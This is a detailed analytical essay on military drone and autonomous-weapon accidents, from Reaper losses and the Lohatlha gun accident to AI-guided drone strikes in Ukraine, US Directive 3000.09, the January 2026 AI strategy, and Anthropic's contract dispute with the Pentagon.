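Iran or its allies shot down many of the Reapers. An official said in July that Iran had downed roughly 30, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an unspecified number crashed after the link to their operators failed. The total of 45 dates from August, and Iran may have shot down more Reapers after the official spoke, so the other 15 were not necessarily all accidents. It can also be unclear why a link failed. The crash is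 a mishap if a part broke, but closer to a combat loss if the enemy jammed the signal.

Even a complete list of causes would not give a mishap rate, because nobody has published the hours these aircraft flew. If ten Reapers crashed accidentally in 50,000 flight hours, the rate would be 20 per 100,000, about six times the Reaper's rate in 2009–2013, but over 300,000 hours it would be 3.3, close to the earlier rate. The large share of drones on the list also does not prove that they are less reliable than crewed aircraft, because Reapers fly slowly and often low, and commanders have good reason to send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot.

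The losses also showed that removing the crew does not by itself make an aircraft expendable. Forty-five Reapers were about a quarter of the fleet and would cost at least $1.35 billion to replace at the lower price. In June, The Washington Times (2026) reported that no production line was making more and that neither the Pentagon nor Congress had a funded plan to replace them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has since asked companies for cheaper drones that the military can afford to lose. In its notice, the unit called relying on aircraft that cost more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against modern air defences, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026).

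### Drone boats off California

The US Navy has had similar trouble with autonomous boats, which steer themselves without a remote pilot. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

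A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical help.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. That resembles the unexpected interactions Perrow described, but the account is too brief to show whether anyone could have foreseen them.

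The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the incidents. The Pentagon did not answer questions about what caused them, but said its tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but defended the safety and capability of its product.

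The collision is a good argument for removing crews, because testers could learn from it with only the boats damaged. The towing accident is less reassuring, because the people handling the drone boat could have drowned even though nobody was aboard it.

### Care for people near the machine

If losing a machine is acceptable, people may take less care to prevent crashes that could hurt someone else. Some of the drone record supports this concern. The military flew Predators without backups over towns and its own bases, and one instructor told investigators in 2007 that crews knew they were flying with "some defective stuff". In June 2013 Army safety officials reported that the Army's drones were crashing at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft. They added that the true rate was higher because commanders were failing to report many mishaps. An organisation cannot learn from crashes it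 does not record, even though later ones could hurt people on the ground.

Several crashes nearly killed people. In August 2011 a 375-pound Army drone hit the wing of a C-130 transport plane over Afghanistan, and the C-130 landed trailing smoke. The same month an armed Predator fell onto two housing compounds in Jalalabad and started a fire. In April 2014 a drone crashed beside a primary school playground in Pennsylvania a few minutes after the children had gone home.

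There is also evidence of care for people on the ground. On six occasions between 2006 and 2012, pilots flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides, because this was considered safer under military guidelines than risking a crash on people near an airfield. A pilot aboard could hardly have done the same. Air Force safety officials told Cowsert that they applied the same standard to drones as to other aircraft. That may be true of how they investigated accidents, but the Predator was not built to the same standard.

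The Post found no deaths in the 418 crashes. If each crash had the same chance of killing someone, that chance was probably below 1 in 140. West Germany lost between 35 and 57 pilots for every 100 Starfighter crashes. At that ratio, the 194 Class A drone crashes would have killed roughly 70 to 110 pilots. Removing the crew therefore almost certainly saved lives overall, even though drones crashed more often. But the remaining danger fell on bystanders and other aircrew, who had less choice about accepting it than a pilot does.

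The record supports only part of the concern. Because the military accepted the loss of drones, it spent less on preventing crashes, which exposed people on the ground to more of them. The record does not show that individual crews cared less about those people. It also covers only crashes. A drone that crashes at random will usually miss everyone, so it is less likely to hurt someone than an autonomous weapon that aims at the wrong person.

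### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Losing a drone may also be less likely to start a war than losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But these incidents differed in other ways too.

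*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the idea in a wargame that varied only the aircraft. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the United States was supporting a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four randomly chosen teams and an MC-12 for the other three, who were told that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

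All three teams in the crewed games recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Some players joked about sending Katunia a bill. In the crewed games, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

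Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If aircraft type had made no difference, the chance that the three teams that chose strikes would be exactly the three with a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35.

The games could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers, using a similar scenario in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

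The players were all American and the stakes were imaginary. Civilian leaders, who would usually make the final decision, might worry more about public opinion. The choice of a Predator, a cheap, ageing model, probably also encouraged restraint. One player remarked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its Predators. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones.

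A milder reaction to each shootdown does not guarantee fewer wars, because rivals may attack drones more often. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were readier to shoot at a drone when they thought its owner was unlikely to retaliate. Suppose that half of all attacks on crewed aircraft lead to retaliatory strikes, but only a tenth of attacks on drones do. If rivals attack drones more than five times as often as they attacked crewed aircraft, replacing crewed aircraft with drones will lead to more retaliatory strikes.

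## Weapons that fired with no operator choosing the target: South Africa in 2007 and Ukraine since 2024

A Reaper's crew chooses its targets, even from thousands of miles away, but in a few other cases weapons have killed people whom no operator had picked out. These cases, which writers on autonomous weapons often list together, are of two kinds. In a malfunction, the weapon fails to work as built, as when a part breaks and a gun swings the wrong way. In an error within design, every part works as built, but the weapon kills the wrong people because its designers or users did not allow for the situation in which it was used.

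After a malfunction, engineers can find the broken part, replace it and check other weapons of the same model. An error within design involves no broken part, and every copy of the weapon would make the same error in the same conditions, so engineers have to change the design or restrict where people use the weapon.

*Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008) describes a US soldier in Afghanistan who entered a distant target's coordinates into a handheld GPS device to call in an air strike. The device warned that its battery was low, so he replaced the battery. He did not know that this reset the coordinates to his own position, and the strike hit his own platoon. The device had not malfunctioned. Its programmers had apparently never imagined that someone would change the battery at that moment.

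*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines failure broadly enough to cover both kinds of event. It calls a failure an accident if the weapon harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. An investigator therefore has to know what the users intended, which is easy when a gun kills soldiers of its own battery but much harder when an enemy's drone kills civilians.

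### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister described the accident to parliament four days later (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, each with a crew of four. The targets were on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set the guns to manual, which meant aiming each one and then clamping its barrels in position.

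The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row, hitting members of the other crews.

Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted and how many shells were fired. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported the next day that the gun had fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the same number in an eighth of a second. That would be at least 7,200 shots a minute from one barrel, far faster than a cannon of this kind can fire. A later report gives eight shells in two seconds. On any of the official figures, the crews had no time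 to react.

### Software or a broken pin?

The software theory appeared within days. Richard Young, an engineer who headed a defence company, told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had helped upgrade the army's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s, and during firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, without Oerlikon's help because of an arms embargo.

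Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) described the weapon as a "robot cannon" that had been under fully automatic control, although Lekota had already said that the guns were in manual mode. A day later, the site's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported the opposing view of Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at Jane's, who suspected that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

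Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the army's board of inquiry found a different mechanical cause, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa or explained how to maintain the part. The board recommended that the army have the guns redesigned and retest them before returning them to service. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police investigation also ruled out software and negligence.

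Young still thought somebody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the guns' end-stops, which keep the barrels inside a set arc, had apparently not been in place. They would have blocked the swing and cut off the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. Young's memories of the 1990s trials are weak evidence about a gun set to manual more than ten years later, but his point about the end-stops does not depend on the software theory. A broken pin explains why the barrels could turn but not why nothing stopped them.

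Outsiders have had difficulty checking the findings. Lekota had promised to publish them, but a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed only that the report was complete. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, demanded its release and asked why the gun's static safety pins had not limited its movement either.

The published findings are still enough to reject the "robot" story. If they are right, this was a component failure in Perrow's sense, and about a fifth of the guns had a defect that an inspection could have found. Each gun had fired at least 500 rounds without trouble shortly before the accident, so recent firing could not replace opening the guns up for inspection.

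Lohatlha is therefore weak evidence about autonomous targeting, because no computer was searching for targets. The gun may not even have fired by itself, since its crew had just resumed firing and someone may have been pressing the trigger as the barrels swung. The accident does support fitting physical stops to any powered weapon, because a stop works whether the fault is in a pin or in software.

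Lekota said both in parliament and when announcing the findings that soldiering was a dangerous vocation. This is the usual way to talk about accepted losses, but the army told parliament that it would not fire any 35 mm anti-aircraft gun again until it knew the cause.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In Ukraine, software reportedly did choose the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test some two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the east of the country. According to SOFX, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI found and attacked targets by itself. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found that the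 victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy called it a one-time test. His account is plausible, since he described it at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London and the technology was available. But he makes drones for a living, and almost everything public about the test comes from him. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

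That position has since become harder to reconcile with Ukraine's own statements. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces in Russian-occupied Crimea were testing AI systems that select targets independently. His statement makes the 2024 story more believable but does not confirm it.

Even if every detail is true, the test is weak evidence of how often such drones make mistakes. They were ordered to destroy everything in an area, so they could hardly attack the wrong thing inside it. Avoiding mistakes depended mainly on whoever chose the area and judged that it held only enemy soldiers. A wounded soldier or one trying to surrender would still have been legally protected, and nobody has explained how the drones would have recognised either. The later flights could show who was dead, but not what the software had identified them as. The public accounts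 also don't explain what happened to all ten drones. Two soldiers and a truck could account for three of them, and the rest may have hit the same targets, missed, or struck something the pilots did not find.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The same day, РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine injured, before the death toll rose to three.

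Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had entirely guided the drone responsible. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

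The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane. Investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and then pick its own target from objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. Instead, it failed to get round a building near the gas station, hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments (CNN Brasil, *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia*, 2026).

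Until then, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Drones that work this way are semi-autonomous. Ukraine says Russia has been testing fully autonomous ones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

### What the wreckage shows

The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is much stronger than the evidence about how it chose a target. The table lists the findings on each separately, as reported in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the New York Times article.

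| Reported finding | What it supports | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether software chose a target or the drone flew to a fixed point |
| The onboard computer held images of the terrain | The drone could use them to keep to its route | Whether it was still on its route when it crashed |
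| The code listed kinds of target, according to Ukrainian experts | The software could look for certain objects | Whether it had found one before the crash |
| Reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones from the attack | Similar drones carried suitable hardware | Whether the drone that killed the three was identical |

Operators in Ukraine steer some drones through a long optical fibre, which also needs no antenna, but investigators would very likely have noticed the spool. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. This does not establish what software they were running.

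The accounts also differ on which drones the computers came from. Meduza says the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to computers found in other Russian drones. The best evidence may have come from drones in the attack that failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

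The findings make onboard target selection likely, but they do not show that it caused the deaths. The drone hit a building on the way to its target, so the fatal error was probably in navigation or obstacle avoidance. An older drone flying to fixed coordinates without sensing its surroundings could have hit the same building.

### Accident, indiscriminate attack or accepted error?

If the Russian planners wanted only to destroy propane tanks, the explosion at the wall was an accident by UNIDIR's definition. But if the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up fuel tanks at a gas station in a city, quite possibly killing more people. Most of the danger to civilians came from a person's choice of where to attack.

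A drone had also damaged a gas station in the city on 23 June, according to Regionews.UA's *Російська атака на Запоріжжя* (2026), and another gas station attack there killed someone on 9 July, according to Костенко's *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). Neither report identifies the weapon as autonomous, but the attacks suggest that Russian forces were deliberately aiming at gas stations.

International law forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A gas station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the published accounts contain no information on whether this one did. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law is hard to apply to such cases because it depends on human intent behind a particular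 attack, whereas here the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

The operators apparently chose a specific gas station as well as a category of target, and could expect people to be there, so this argument understates their role. An artillery crew that shells a crossroads does not pick out its victims either, but its decision can still be judged under the law. The argument is stronger for a drone that searches a whole district for anything resembling a tank, because nobody has looked at the place where it attacks.

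The deaths could also have resulted from an error rate that somebody had accepted. Suppose tests had shown that one drone in five hits something other than its target, and that each drone's error is independent. In a group of six, the chance that at least one hits the wrong thing is 74 per cent. A planner who knew this and still sent the group over a city would have knowingly accepted that risk. With an error rate of one in 100, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. If the drones share a flaw, however, their errors are not independent, and all six may make the same mistake in the same street.

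Nothing published shows what Russia had measured. If nobody had measured the rate, no official could have accepted it in the sense that the US safety standard requires, and the city was in effect a test range, which is worse than accepting a known risk.

These explanations can overlap, since a planner can accept a known error rate in an attack that is unlawful anyway. To tell them apart, an investigator would need records from both before the launch and during the flight.

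| Possible explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | A fault message, or a sensor that stopped working before the crash |
| Error within design | Working sensors, with stored images showing that the software misread the building or missed it |
| Accepted error rate | Results of test flights among buildings, an estimate of civilian deaths, and the name of whoever approved the attack |
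| Indiscriminate attack | Orders that identify no military objective, or no attempt to check for civilians |

Flight records would also have to include the objects the software evaluated, its confidence score for each, and the model version. Without the version, investigators could not repeat the flight in a simulator to see whether the drone would make the same mistake.

### Why so little evidence survives

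An attack drone leaves investigators much less evidence than the weapons in earlier accidents did. The *Vincennes* kept tapes, the Tornado carried a data recorder, and both Patriot and Aegis crews could explain what they had believed. At Lohatlha, the army could open up all 48 guns. An attack drone has no crew to question, and it is designed to blow up along with its computer. Small Wars Journal points out that without a data link there may be no operator logs or video either, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

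The computers that do survive are a poor sample, because an intact one usually comes from a drone that failed to explode and may have failed in other ways too. Ukraine has the wreckage, while Russia has the orders, the test results and the training data, and each side has reasons to publish selectively. Russia also has a reason to encrypt the next computer, since Ukrainian experts could read this one. Encryption would leave investigators with even less evidence.

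Ukrainian experts recovered at least some information about what such drones saw or targeted, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far in calling this impossible to verify. The side that launched the drone may know less than the side it hit. The drone could store camera images on board, but the side that launched it can seldom collect them from enemy territory. The drone could transmit the images instead, but an enemy can jam the signal or use it to locate the drone. Avoiding jamming is one of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous.

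Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for an international authority to investigate such incidents. This authority could examine wreckage more impartially than either side, but it would still need the attacker's records.

A second drone can film the result, as Ukraine's pilots reportedly did in 2024. The footage helps, but it shows the damage and not the reason for it, and a force is unlikely to film every strike. If one strike in 100 killed civilians by mistake, a force that filmed 20 strikes would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing none of these mistakes.

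## US policy on autonomous weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 AI strategy

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons, and its latest known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If an American company built a drone like the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, the directive would require three senior Pentagon officials to approve it before full development, and three to approve it again before troops could use it. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, but its tests and reviews take time. In January 2026 Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster and to treat delay as the greater danger.

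### What counts as a failure

The directive's main safety aim is to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that destroys the right tank and also kills a civilian is not an unintended engagement if the commander had foreseen the death and the law permitted it.

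The directive's broad definition of failure includes software errors, jamming, decoys, human mistakes and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a weapon can fail even if every part works as built. Developers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The department does not require the lowest possible risk, because that would mean never firing the weapon.

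The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Walske's limit for nuclear weapons, one chance in a million per accident, at least gave engineers a number to design for.

The directive's best-known requirement, that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is just as open to interpretation. It does not require a person to choose each target. A commander might study an area, decide that it contains only enemy vehicles, and release a drone there for 20 minutes. The directive has no test for whether that was enough judgment.

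### Tests and approvals

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests, however the department buys it. The tests must allow for an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for "emergent" behaviour, which is unexpected behaviour that arises from the way the parts work together. Perrow was concerned with similar interactions, but testers will find only those that occur in their tests. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions.

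Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When developers change the software, they must check that the safety features still work. The Pentagon's operational test office can order more tests if a change gives the weapon a new way of operating. These rules are harder to apply when the change is a retrained model.

The senior review is an additional step, held once before development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that operators can understand the controls and switch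 the weapon off. The table shows how the rules apply to weapons like those in earlier cases.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper whose crew chooses each target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode, defending a ship or base from a missile attack | No | Operators supervise it, and its targets are equipment |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones | No | A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
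| Autonomous jammer that blocks enemy radios | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes | The exemptions cover only attacks on equipment |
| Drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Yes | No exemption covers this use |
| Approved drone retrained for a very different set of targets | Yes, again | The change goes beyond the earlier approval |

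Patriot's automatic mode is therefore exempt, although an automatic launch killed an American pilot in 2003. The exemption allows for the speed of missile attacks and is based on the assumption that an operator can step in, but the 2003 accidents showed that an operator may be able to do little in the time available. The exemption also depends on the weapon's intended use, so a commander who wanted to send a defensive weapon out to hunt for targets would need specific approval first.

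In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. This waiver does not extend to the testing requirements.

### From 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, explains the later revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to support the reviewers. Experts told the outlet that these changes turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

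Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not a radical change, and considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical dangers. Some gaps in the 2012 directive remained. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive still excluded autonomous cyber weapons because other policies covered them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

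The senior review is hard to evaluate. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through it. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official refused to discuss individual weapons. The lack of known cases would show that the directive had restrained developers only if they had avoided designs that needed review. Every weapon could instead have fallen under an exemption, or the reviews could have been secret.

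The 2023 version was apparently still in force in mid-2026, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treats it as current policy. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### The strategy of January 2026

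On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which used the Pentagon's new name. In it, the Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One project, Swarm Forge, brings combat units together with technology companies to try new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. A third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

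Other orders apply to the whole department. Officials must be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. They must write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful uses. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Progress reports must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the unclassified text includes no comparable order to count errors or accidents.

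Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, in a passage on removing "blockers". This could mean either that tests are obstacles or that obstacles are delaying tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw at least some testing rules as obstacles.

Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board could conceivably waive its tests and reviews, even though the directive reserves its own waiver power for the deputy secretary. Hegseth did not mention the directive or resolve this conflict. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set up the board. His office also holds one of the three votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter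 development, so he is responsible for both reviewing these weapons and speeding up their development.

### "Imperfect alignment"

In the memorandum, Hegseth told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. For example, a targeting model would be imperfectly aligned if it learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them and so attacked muddy tractors. If Hegseth meant the term this way, he was accepting that some AI systems would not behave as intended.

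But the word appears in that form only once and is not defined. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "align" means bringing policies into agreement, as when Hegseth orders officials to align existing AI guidance with his strategy. So he could have meant that offices should not wait until all their plans agree. The sentence comes in a passage about the speed of adoption, which fits either meaning.

Even on the first reading, this is not risk acceptance as the system safety standard defines it, because Hegseth was not accepting a specific hazard that a team had rated. He ranked one class of risk above another without estimating either, and set no limit on acceptable misalignment. An official could quote the sentence to hurry a project but would find little support in the memorandum for stopping one.

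The 30-day target could conflict with the need for thorough testing. Suppose a team has 30 days to test a new model for choosing targets and can run 100 realistic trials a day. If the model makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that upper limit, about five in 5,000 attacks would be on the wrong target. The 30-day target does not require anyone to use a new model in a weapon, and most of the department's staff will use these models for office work. The danger is greater for projects such as Agent Network, where a model's advice may lead directly to an attack.

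### Fewer testers

In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The armed services run most of these tests, and a central office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks their plans and results. Directive 3000.09 also makes this office responsible for test standards for autonomous weapons and for deciding whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

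In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

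Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, and the services can still test weapons without it. But the services also want the weapons, so an independent tester has less reason than they do to overlook bad results. Good tests are also not enough if nobody corrects the faults. Before 2003, the Army knew of a fault in the Patriot and left it uncorrected. A smaller office would have fewer people to find such faults and keep checking whether they had been fixed.

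### The case for speed

Hegseth described military AI as a race, in which an army that waits for a nearly perfect weapon may face an enemy who already has a good one. Michael has argued that the department used too little AI in the past, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). President Trump added to the pressure in June by ordering the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

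Delay can also kill people, as the slow correction of Patriot's timing error may have done at Dhahran. Troops under drone attack similarly need new defences quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten the approval process for weapons that can destroy drones.

Another argument is that people learn from use. Hegseth wanted developers to give AI tools to operators, get feedback within days and send out improvements faster than the enemy could adapt. Ding recommends a similar approach for military software. Naval aviators learned to fly jets in a similar way, though many of them died doing so.

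### The case against

Delaying a weapon for more tests does more harm if the weapon could be saving lives now. Suppose a new defence against drones would save four lives a month in a war, and six more months of tests would reveal any serious flaw. Waiting would lead to 24 more deaths. If an undiscovered flaw would kill 100 people, the tests save lives overall only when the chance of such a flaw is above 24 per cent. In peacetime nobody dies for lack of the weapon, so even a small chance of the flaw justifies the wait, unless having the weapon early would deter a war.

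Hegseth told officials to weigh risks in peacetime as they would in war. The United States was at war with Iran within two months, so the assumption soon became realistic for some weapons, but it is a poor guide for a weapon that will not reach troops for several years. Officials could also approve a weapon for some places before others. For example, they could use a new drone defence at a remote base but keep it away from busy airspace until testers know more about it.

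People can learn from using a system only if they notice its errors and survive them. A clerk can see that a chatbot has written a bad memo and report it the same day. An attack drone that hits the wrong vehicle may leave no usable record, so its developers could receive praise for a successful strike and wrongly conclude that the drone worked.

Rushing a weapon into service can make it less useful, as the long-lasting restrictions on Patriot after 2003 showed. A few early accidents could lead commanders to leave an autonomous weapon switched off, or to require approvals that remove its speed advantage.

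Finally, there is no agreed point at which to stop a project. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and the strategy sets no limit on imperfect alignment. Managers can therefore continue a project after each bad test by arguing that the next update will fix the problem and that a rival is not waiting.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who may accept these risks went to court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the military prohibited uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

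The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained during the negotiations that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not on doubts about the military's expertise. In public, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

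Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use emergency powers to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

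Anthropic and the government were worried about different kinds of reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would make mistakes in choosing whom to kill. The government later argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might alter Claude so that it failed to do a job the military needed.

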